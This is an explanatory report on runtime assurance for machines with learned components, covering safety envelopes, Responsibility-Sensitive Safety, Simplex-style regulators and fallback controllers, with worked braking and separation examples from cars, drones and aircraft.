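# Regulators, adaptors and modular assurance for systems with learned components

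## Why learned components are placed under supervision

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include neural networks that steer drones or find pedestrians in camera images. Such networks can do things that nobody knows how to write rules for, but engineers can rarely show in advance that a network will behave safely in every situation it meets. Where a mistake could injure someone, they often place a simpler part between the learned component and the machinery it controls.

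That simpler part is the regulator. It passes, alters or replaces each proposed action to keep the system within its envelope, the specified set of states and actions allowed on safety, legal or ethical grounds. (This report uses "regulator" only for software or hardware, and calls a public body that approves or oversees systems an "authority".) Some systems also have an adaptor, a component that changes the system's behaviour, thresholds or constraints based on experience. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, which means monitoring an unverified component while it runs and intervening when necessary, instead of proving it safe beforehand.

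### What proof and testing can establish

Conventional safety engineering requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers state what the system must do, write specifications that would achieve it, and check the implementation against those specifications. They cannot fully do this for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so a proof has no complete specification to work from. Developers instead train the network by adjusting millions or even billions of numerical weights until it performs well on its examples, and hope that it will do equally well on similar cases. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng,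 Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the same gap between safety requirements, which concern objects and their locations, and the network's computation, which uses pixels and internal features.

Researchers can sometimes prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to an input will not change a network's output. Bloomfield and Rushby objected that these guarantees had scaled only to relatively simple systems, and that they do not address the main concern, because a network with stable outputs can still be wrong. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues still reported severe problems of scale and specification for systems that include large language and vision models.

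The range of possible inputs is also open-ended. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise self-driving car ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any training set would have included such an event. Such rare cases do not seem to become scarcer as developers collect more of them, so a bigger training set reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

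Testing cannot replace supervision for the most serious failures because it would take too long. Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type, which means a rate of about one per billion (10⁹) flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for another *n* hours without failing are about even. Direct evidence for the aviation target would therefore take around 10⁹ hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than a century.

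Aircraft software still gets approved because its engineers understand it well enough to have good reason to believe, before testing, that it contains no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with this prior confidence, *n* failure-free hours can support confidence in about 10*n* more. If a manufacturer needs confidence for only the first year of service, say 10⁵ hours across a small fleet, then 10⁴ hours of testing are enough, and each year of operation supplies evidence for the next. This tenfold extrapolation may not be valid for a learned component, because nobody has the prior understanding that would justify it. Aviation has no substitute either. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found no broadly accepted technique for determining how often machine-learning components fail.

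Cars offer a more forgiving test of the method, because human drivers set the benchmark and they kill people fairly often. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *R* be the probability of driving one mile without a fatality. Then *n* miles without a fatality give confidence *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ that the true rate is no worse than the benchmark, and so

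*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

For 95% confidence, *n* is 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance on average, with about a one in twenty chance of causing none. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper bound, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

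Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the shorter distance of 275 million. This is strong evidence that its fleet is safer than human drivers on the more common harms, with 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles against a human benchmark of 0.21. Kalra and Paddock expected this evidence to come sooner, since injuries are frequent enough for a few million miles to reveal a difference. Whether the fleet also has a lower death rate remains open, because the figure of 275 million miles holds only if nobody dies in them, and Waymo's headline comparison pools deaths with serious injuries. At four million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo has given for its fleet, 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

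Waymo also made the comparison itself, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. A more basic limitation is that the evidence became available only after the cars were on the road. Waymo describes the data as retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its software is ready. Retraining a network also changes its weights, so miles driven by the old version count as evidence for the new one only if someone can argue that the change did no harm.

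### The basic loop

A regulator can avoid some of these problems. In each cycle, sensors supply an estimate of the current state, *x*, and the learned component proposes an action, *p*. The regulator uses both to choose an action, *a* = *r*(*x*, *p*), which the motors, brakes or control surfaces carry out. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) say the regulator should first keep the state within its safety constraints and then keep *a* as close to *p* as those constraints allow, so it leaves a safe proposal unchanged.

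An adaptor works on a longer timescale. It takes in the consequences of past actions and may tighten a threshold, add a constraint or alter how the learned component behaves.

Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with an example in which a human pilot takes the place of the learned component. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The designers did not need a theory of why a pilot might dive in order to build this system.

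The main attraction is that a regulator works the same way whatever the source of the command. Verifying it does not become harder as the controller beneath it grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change that controller, so a team could in principle retrain a network every week under the same regulator. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, which a regulator can add to but not replace. A regulator also costs money, adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to target. They therefore advise leaving it out if a simple controller can meet the requirements or if designers can verify the complex one exhaustively.

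### The assurance case

Somebody still has to argue that the supervised system is safe, usually with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. It divides a top claim into subclaims until each rests on evidence such as a measurement or an experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a specified portion of airspace. The top claim would be that it stays inside. The subclaims might be that a conventional navigation system reports the position accurately, that the regulator detects the approaching boundary early enough, and that a conventional guidance system can then turn the aircraft back. None of these subclaims refers to the neural network that flies the aircraft. Engineers can also assemble such a case from modules, hoping to replace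 one part of the system without redoing the whole argument.

### Origins and names

Engineers used supervision before they applied it to neural networks. Nuclear power stations back up their operating controls with a separate shutdown system, on which the safety guarantee rests. The Simplex architecture of the 1990s applied similar thinking to control software. In Simplex, a complex controller runs the system until a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified one. Zheng and colleagues still propose a Simplex layer as the last line of defence for systems that contain today's large models.

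Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues developed the best-known pairing of a regulator with an adaptor in 2009. The regulator, called an ethical governor, held an autonomous weapon to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that most people in the field regard it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The adaptor was a prototype based on a mathematical model of guilt, described in *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009). According to Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots*, the model changed the robot's later behaviour so that events such as unexpectedly high battle damage would recur less often; the demonstration took place in simulation.

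*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the governor's successors from robots that simulate the outcomes of candidate actions before choosing one to designs that combine learned estimates of risk with symbolic rules. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) keeps the name "governor" for a component that supervises robotic manipulation.

Several fields reinvented the regulator independently, as Hobbs and colleagues remark, and the vocabulary shows it.

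| Field | The supervised component | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Control engineering | primary, advanced, nominal or unverified controller | run time assurance mechanism, safety filter |
| Aviation architecture | complex function | runtime assurance wrapper (monitor, switch and backup together) |
| Dependability engineering | primary system | guard, monitor |
| Reinforcement learning | policy | shield |
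| Machine ethics | behavioural controller | ethical governor |

The fallback controller is a simpler and better verified controller that takes over when the learned component is no longer allowed to act. It is also called the backup, recovery, reversionary or safety controller. A reference governor is different because it changes the target that the main controller receives, before that controller computes an action. Hobbs and colleagues do not count it as runtime assurance.

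### The argument in six premises

Under all these names, the case for supervising a learned component has roughly the same shape.

1. The envelope captures the harms that matter.
2. From every state that the system can reach under supervision, a safe response remains available.
3. The regulator has accurate enough information about the situation to tell when that response is necessary.
4. The regulator acts in time, and no command can reach the actuators without passing through it.
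5. All of this holds whatever the learned component proposes.
6. Adaptation preserves all of this: premises 1 to 5 remain true after any change that the adaptor makes.

Therefore the system stays within the envelope, and most of the safety evidence can attach to the regulator instead of the learned component.

Premises 2 to 6 are enough to keep the system within its envelope, but staying there is only worthwhile if premise 1 also holds. The City of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A robotaxi can do that without hitting anyone, so an envelope that covered only collisions would classify such behaviour as safe.

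The second half of the conclusion depends on premise 5. Hobbs and colleagues claim outright that a verified regulator keeps the system safe "regardless of the chosen primary controller". However, they derive this guarantee from a mathematical model of the system, and they warn that it no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

How well the argument works depends heavily on the application. It works well for the aircraft in its block of airspace, because conventional instruments can supply all the information the regulator needs. A self-driving car is much harder. Its regulator needs the positions of pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually come from a learned perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking an action against a faulty picture of the road achieves nothing. If the regulator relies on learned perception, premise 3 requires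 evidence about a learned component, which is the problem the argument was meant to avoid.

Even in aviation, supervising a learned component leaves a problem unsolved. The industry grades the rigour of software development from level A, the strictest, to level E. According to Fenn and colleagues, when the regulator and its backup carry level A, current processes still require that the learned component reach at least level C, that the regulator correctly detect all of the component's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and that none of those failures disable the regulator. Isolating the regulator from the learned component could in principle meet the third requirement, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two for a neural network.

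## The safety envelope: safe, recoverable and trigger states

An envelope has to capture the right harms (premise 1), and the system must always have some way of staying inside it (premise 2). A simple example illustrates both premises. A car is driving at speed *v* straight towards a stationary obstacle a distance *d* ahead. Full braking slows the car at a rate *b*. A learned component controls the accelerator and brakes, and the fallback controller can only apply full braking.

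### Three sets of states

The state of this system is its speed and distance. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) defines three sets of states that a designer needs to distinguish.

- The safe set, *S*, contains the states in which no specified harm has occurred. For the car, this means *d* ≥ 0.
- The recoverable set, *R*, contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system in *S*. A car needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, so *R* is *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*.
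- The trigger set, *T*, contains the states in which the regulator stays quiet. When the state leaves *T*, the regulator intervenes.

Each set must lie inside the next, so *T* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *S*.

A car travelling at 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so *R* begins 40 m from the obstacle. At 30 m the car is still in *S* because it has not hit anything, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. Al-Eryani calls it a common error to confuse *R* with *S*, and describes a monitor that trips in such a state as "late by construction". A small fixed margin is not enough. If the regulator brakes 5 m before the obstacle, the car still hits it at almost 19 m/s. The margin has to grow with the square of the speed, from 10 m at 10 m/s to 90 m at 30 m/s. *T* must be smaller than *R*, because sensors, computers and brakes all take time to act.

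*R* also depends on the road surface. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that rain and snow lengthen braking distances by reducing friction. If a wet road cuts *b* to 3 m/s², *R* begins at 67 m. A regulator still set for a dry road would not brake until the car was 40 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 12.6 m/s.

Sometimes *R* and *S* are the same. If the only constraint is a speed limit, a car travelling at exactly the limit can stay within it by easing off the accelerator. The two sets differ when the system has momentum, or some other tendency, that the fallback controller cannot cancel immediately. Hobbs and colleagues call *S* the "constraint set" and use "safe set" only for *R*.

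The size of *R* also depends on the fallback controller. One that could steer as well as brake might save the car at 30 m if the next lane were empty. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve with the available machinery. Recovery should end in a state that the system can maintain indefinitely. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly to a safe circular holding pattern.

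For the car, *R* can be calculated in one line of algebra. For complex systems, exact methods quickly become impractical, and approximate methods can return a set much smaller than the true one. That error is on the safe side, but it makes the regulator intervene unnecessarily.

### Invariance and recoverability

A set is invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it while that controller is running. *R* is invariant under the fallback controller. For example, a car that starts braking 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s stays in *R* until it stops. *R* need not be invariant under the learned component, which may drive the car out of *R* if left running, but the regulator must intervene while the state is still recoverable.

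Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, build a method on this difference. They object that many safety filters need an accurate model of the whole system under the controller driving it. These models are least accurate at the limits of performance, such as when tyres start to slip, where a fast robot operates much of the time. They instead certify a trusted recovery controller and let the other controller run unaltered until the system switches to the recovery controller.

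Their certificate covers a "tube" of states around a safe reference path. They measure distance from the path with a specially constructed measure that includes velocities as well as positions. If the system is a distance *L* from the path when the recovery controller takes over, after *t* seconds it is at most *L*e^(−*γt*) away, where *γ* is a rate verified beforehand. At the edge of a tube of radius *r*, recovery reduces the distance at a rate of at least *γr*, so disturbances and modelling errors cannot push the system out if they increase the distance no faster than that.

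In simulation, a quadrotor drone flew twenty times past an obstacle, and its controllers were not given the obstacle's exact size. The fast controller planned for an obstacle smaller than any that could occur, while the recovery controller planned for the largest. The drone reached its goal safely every time, in 5.2 seconds on average. A filter that blended the commands of the same two controllers was also safe every time, but took 6.7 seconds. The faster flights passed closer to the obstacle, with a minimum clearance of 15 cm, compared with 23 cm for the filter.

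Berrueta and colleagues then tested the method on a full-size autonomous racecar, which followed an aggressive racing line in the rain at up to 20 m/s. Over 30 minutes the system switched to a more conservative line eight times, and each time the car's sideways error fell. In the recovery they describe in detail, the system switched 0.93 seconds before the predicted breach.

The racecar result is good evidence that the method can run in real time on real hardware, but weak evidence that it is reliable, since eight successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 31% at 95% confidence. The proof covers only a single switch to the recovery controller. Switching back to the aggressive controller safely requires a further condition, which the researchers leave to future work, although the car evidently did switch back between recoveries.

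### How engineers specify an envelope

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis. They list the losses they want to prevent, work out which states could lead to each one, and write constraints that exclude those states. Hobbs and colleagues count property damage, pollution and failure of the mission among the possible losses, as well as injury. In one of their examples, an aircraft flies in formation at the same altitude as a leader. The loss is a collision, and the constraint is that the two stay at least 30 m apart:

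√((*x*_L − *x*_W)² + (*y*_L − *y*_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0,

where L marks the leader's coordinates and W the wingman's. *S* is the set of states that satisfy every such constraint at once. A wingman 31 m away satisfies this one, but if it is closing too fast to turn away it is already outside *R*.

Physical limits, including the strength of the brakes, the thrust of the engines and the loads that the structure can bear, determine how much smaller *R* is than *S*. The operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers design and assure the system, determines which values of those limits they may use. If the domain of the example car includes only dry roads, its engineers can use 5 m/s² for braking, but something must then stop the car from driving in the rain. If the domain includes wet roads, they can use 3 m/s² everywhere and accept that the car will brake earlier than necessary on dry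 roads. They could also have the car estimate its grip as it drives, but the envelope would then depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

Some requirements concern timing and order, which a constraint on the present position and speed cannot express. Temporal logic, a formal language for such requirements, adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). A rule for a robotaxi that finds itself in the way of a fire engine might read

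□(blocking → ◇≤10 s clear),

meaning that whenever the car blocks an emergency vehicle, it must clear the way within ten seconds. Engineers can turn this back into a constraint on states by adding a timer to the state. *R* then contains only the states in which the car still has enough time and room to move. Ethical and legal rules often need this kind of treatment too.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

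On a public road, whether a state is recoverable also depends on what other drivers do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed an influential way to account for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance technology.

They aim for a car that never causes an accident and that can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They don't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from driving into it. This aim is their mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, which covers harm done to others. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* lists five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on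 right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any collision that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS makes such rules precise by pairing a condition with a "proper response", an action that keeps the car safe if it starts when the condition calls for it. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance:

*d*_min = max{0, *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*_r + *aρ*)²/2*b*_min − *v*_f²/2*b*_max}.

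*v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at *b*_max, the hardest braking the rules allow for. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate, *a*, for the whole reaction time and only then brakes, at a rate of at least *b*_min. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, and the third gives its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

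Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. Let *ρ* be 0.8 seconds, the value that *SafeCast* (2025), a study of how to predict the movements of traffic, uses for highways. With illustrative values of 2 m/s² for *a*, 5 m/s² for *b*_min and 8 m/s² for *b*_max, the distance is

16 + 0.6 + 46.7 − 25 = 38.3 m.

If the rear car could start braking instantly, it would need a gap of only 40 − 25 = 15 m, the difference between the two stopping distances. The set *S* begins at 0 m, *R* at 15 m and *T* at 38.3 m. The extra 23.3 m between *R* and *T* allows for the reaction time.

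Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used theorem-proving software to prove that, within the rule's model, the cars never collide if they start at least *d*_min apart and both obey the limits on braking and acceleration. The key step is to show that the rear car's possible stopping point always stays behind the front car's.

The proof assumes that the front driver never brakes harder than *b*_max. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 43.3 m, which is 5 m more than the rule requires. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops almost instantly, the last term falls nearly to zero and the rear car may need over 60 m. The rear car must also detect the one ahead, and a perception failure can make the rule useless. Strauss and Mitsch use their model to generate monitors that check whether the observed motion still fits the model. These monitors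 can detect when the front car has broken an assumption, but a collision may be unavoidable by then.

Designers could assume much harder braking, but the car would then leave very long gaps. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations for testing, already describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. *SafeCast* infers the limits from the past movements of surrounding vehicles, partly to reduce this caution, but the safety of a regulator that used such limits would depend on the inference being right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers and public authorities to agree on the values. That seems right, because *b*_max is partly a decision about how much bad driving by others a car should be able to handle safely.

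### Is the envelope complete?

A proof that a system stays in its envelope does not show that premise 1 is true. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which asks whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which asks whether they built the right system. Similarly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car can make a dangerous decision even when its hardware and software run without a fault.

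The drone experiment shows how badly a regulator can fail when it enforces the wrong safety envelope. Berrueta and colleagues also tested a standard safety filter, set to keep the drone out of a ball with a radius of 30 cm. The real obstacles measured at least 66 cm from centre to surface, and the drone crashed in all twenty trials. The researchers explain that the set the filter protected was not the true safe set. The experiment does not compare filtering and switching fairly, since the successful methods had the correct upper limit on the obstacle's size.

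In that case the envelope had the right kind of constraint but the wrong number. It is harder to notice when an envelope leaves out a kind of harm entirely. In the Cruise accident in San Francisco, the car dragged a pedestrian who was already underneath it, which a minimum following distance does nothing to prevent. Engineers could add a rule that the car must stay still after any impact until someone has checked underneath it. But that rule would be dangerous on a railway crossing, so it would need exceptions, and each exception could also be wrong.

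RSS has gaps of this sort because it concentrates on responsibility for collisions. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises how RSS assigns responsibility when a car helps someone by departing from the proper response. For example, a driver might brake less sharply than the rule requires so that a lorry behind has more room to stop. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the RSS rule for following another vehicle to air traffic over cities, cautions that the rule guarantees safe separation but not the flow of traffic. On a road, poor flow can cause harm if it delays an ambulance.

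Nobody can prove that an envelope is complete, because the proof would need a complete list of harms to check it against. One way to make an omission less likely is to have two teams analyse the hazards separately and compare their lists. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30/24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Real teams share training and blind spots, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

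Driving experience can reveal hazards that nobody thought of, but only slowly. A hazard that arises on average once in a million hours has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that developers can accumulate many of their miles on empty roads, where little can go wrong.

Simulation is faster, but a simulator contains only the hazards that its developers included. It may also become unrealistic when the driving software changes, because the new version might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator does not model. Similarly, a car can pass every scenario on a test list because its developers tuned it to the list, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the argument that it will then handle other situations weak at best.

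The most direct evidence against an envelope is a harm that occurs while the system satisfies every constraint. For example, San Francisco's reports of obstructed emergency crews would be evidence against an envelope that only rules out collisions. The regulator does not intervene in such cases, so developers have to look beyond its interventions to complaints, injuries and near misses that occurred when it did nothing, and ask whether a new constraint would have prevented them.

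## Regulators that switch to a fallback controller

In each cycle, the simplest kind of regulator either passes on the learned component's command unchanged or replaces it with the fallback controller's command. Most designs of this kind descend from the Simplex architecture. Engineers first proposed Simplex as a safe way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines, and later used it to update control software while a machine was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*).

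### How Simplex works

Simplex has three parts.

- The advanced controller runs the system most of the time. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A learned component can take this role.
- The baseline controller is the fallback. It may perform poorly, or do nothing except bring the system to a halt, but engineers have verified it.
- The decision module chooses which of the two controls the system.

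In each cycle, sensors measure the state and both controllers compute a command. The decision module sends the learned component's command to the actuators if the state is in the trigger set *T*, and the fallback's command otherwise. The chosen controller then acts until the next decision.

Engineers have to prove two things about this loop:

1. The fallback keeps the recoverable set *R* invariant.
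2. The next decision comes before the system can leave *R*. If the state is in *T* at one decision, nothing the learned component does can take it out of *R* before the next.

Safety follows by induction, provided the system starts in *R*. If it is in *R* at one decision, it is still in *R* at the next, whichever controller acted in between.

### How early the switch must come

The second proof depends on timing. In the braking example, with the car at 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², *R* begins 40 m from the obstacle. Suppose that the module decides every 0.1 s and that the learned component can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in between. In the worst case it accelerates for the whole interval. The car then covers

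20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.0 m

and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 20.3²/(2 × 5) = 41.2 m to stop. The switch must therefore come at about 43.2 m. If the module waited until 40 m, a car at just over 40 m would carry on, find itself 38 m away at the next decision, and hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s despite full braking.

In general, the switching distance is the RSS distance to a stationary car in front, with the decision interval in place of the reaction time. Deciding every 0.01 s would reduce it to 40.3 m, and deciding every 0.5 s would increase it to 56.6 m. Delays in the sensors and brakes increase it further.

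Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, sort situations into four levels of risk, called "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". Their software tries to prove that switching decisions come often enough to catch a rise in risk, and that the fallback can return the system to "safer" within a time limit without passing through "bad".

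For one car following another, they place the boundaries between levels one decision interval apart. In the braking example, the boundaries would be at 43.2, 46.5 and 49.8 m. A regulator set to switch at 49.8 m could be wrong at two decisions in a row, perhaps because of a sensor error, and still stop the car in time. But it would interrupt the learned component 6.6 m earlier than a regulator that was never wrong.

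### Switching back

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the learned component. Hobbs and colleagues call a regulator unlatched if it returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. An unlatched regulator interrupts the learned component less, but it may switch rapidly between controllers near the boundary, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched regulator might keep the fallback in control for a fixed time, until the system reaches a particular state, or until a person has looked at the problem.

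A common compromise is to use two thresholds and return control only when the state is well inside *T*. If the module never returns control outside *T*, the two proofs above cover any number of switches in either direction.

It can be hard to prove that the system will return to a state where the learned component may resume. Nigam and Talcott had this difficulty with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They had made the safety margins proportional to speed, so the four levels merged as the car slowed, and they could not readily demonstrate recovery. They solved this by counting any sufficiently slow car as "safer", which makes the proof easier but assumes that a stationary car is safe.

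### Three variants

NASA researchers have checked the basic argument by machine. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, described the Simplex loop in PVS, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The user supplies a safety property, a condition that the monitor checks, and a condition from which the fallback can take over. These play the roles of *S*, *T* and *R*. A general theorem then guarantees safety if the user can prove three things:

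- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition or the takeover condition holds.
- Whenever the learned component runs under the monitor, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the takeover condition holds.
- From any state that meets the takeover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The learned component can remain a black box. In their example of a vehicle approaching a wall, the team assumed only a limit on how hard the vehicle could accelerate. They report finding the longest allowable time between checks by working through the proof.

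Premise 5 says that the system is safe whatever the learned component proposes, but this holds only if acceleration stays within the limit assumed in the proof. In the braking example, if the motor could deliver 6 m/s² instead of 3, the car would need 44.5 m, and a regulator set to 43.2 m would sometimes switch too late. The machinery, or a simple limiter in front of it, therefore has to enforce that limit. Slagel and colleagues leave the user to choose the rule for switching back to the learned component, although they outline how to add one. They do not address the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

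Black-Box Simplex removes the need for a verified fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with a check in every cycle:

1. The learned component proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller adds further commands to make a complete plan, which should end in a state that is safe forever, such as standing still.
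3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

The system always has a checked plan in reserve, so even a faulty fallback cannot make it unsafe. The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan, and an accurate model of the system.

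This check can also intervene later than a rule based only on the current state, because it uses the command the learned component proposes instead of the worst possible command. At 42.5 m from the obstacle, the state-based rule has to brake whatever the component proposes. This check would let the car coast for one more cycle, since coasting and then braking takes 42 m, but it would reject a proposal to accelerate at 3 m/s², which takes 43.2 m.

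Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, twelve robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side. An optimising controller that the researchers had deliberately weakened stood in for the learned component, and the decision module overrode it ten times. All twelve robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, with a required minimum of 1.7.

In another test, F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. Their fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed with two aircraft in mind. When three aircraft used the networks directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft,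 both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,600 feet apart and so disturbed their routes much less. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely by circling as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

In the fifteen-aircraft test the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, a margin of half a foot. That is enough when the decision module's model matches the simulated aircraft exactly, but real aircraft would need more. The researchers showed how to allow for uncertain positions and disturbances, and the check for seven robots took only about two milliseconds, but those robots had much simpler dynamics than an F-16.

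Computing time is the other constraint. The software simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If a single processor handled fifteen aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, but a 90-degree turn at the system's fastest commanded rate takes 30 seconds. If a check finishes late, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored plan, but they may never complete their mission.

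Barrier-based Simplex does more of the safety analysis in advance. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) prove the fallback safe with a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose sign marks a region that the system never leaves under the fallback's control. They then derive the switching rule automatically, using a Taylor expansion to estimate how much the function could change before the next decision.

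In the braking example, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, the distance to spare after a full stop. With the car accelerating at 3 m/s², *h* falls at 20 + 20 × 3/5 = 32 m/s, or 3.2 m in 0.1 s. The second-order term adds 0.024 m, so the regulator must switch when *h* drops to 3.224 m. At that point *d* is 43.2 m, as before. The calculation takes almost no computing time.

Damare and colleagues applied the method to a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, controlled by a neural network. The system stayed safe even under adversarial attacks on the neural network. A later, more general version, presented in *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, also works when engineers have only an approximate model of the system, if they know a bound on its error. In that paper's experiments with an unsafe controller,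 the switch came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The method therefore need not be very cautious, but it requires a barrier certificate, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as typically difficult to find.

All three variants rely on a model. The NASA framework and the barrier method use it before deployment, while Black-Box Simplex uses it in every cycle. Black-Box Simplex is the better choice when the fallback is too complex to verify and the computer is fast enough to use the model this often. If the computer is slow but the system is simple enough to analyse, a rule derived in advance is better.

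### A hardware test: one computer, two domains

A correct switching rule does not protect the system if the learned component's software can crash or bypass the regulator (premise 4). Neural networks usually run on large operating systems such as Linux, with a lot of third-party code that attackers could exploit. Nesti and colleagues separate the network from the regulator with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs in the "rich" domain, while the decision module and the fallback run in the "safe" domain. Only the safe domain controls the motors, so the network's commands must pass through it.

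The researchers first balanced a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. They calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover it. The system switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the neural network only when the index fell below 0.1. In their demonstration, a push unbalanced the pendulum, the network made matters worse, and the fallback steadied it. The module also checks whether the network's output arrives on time.

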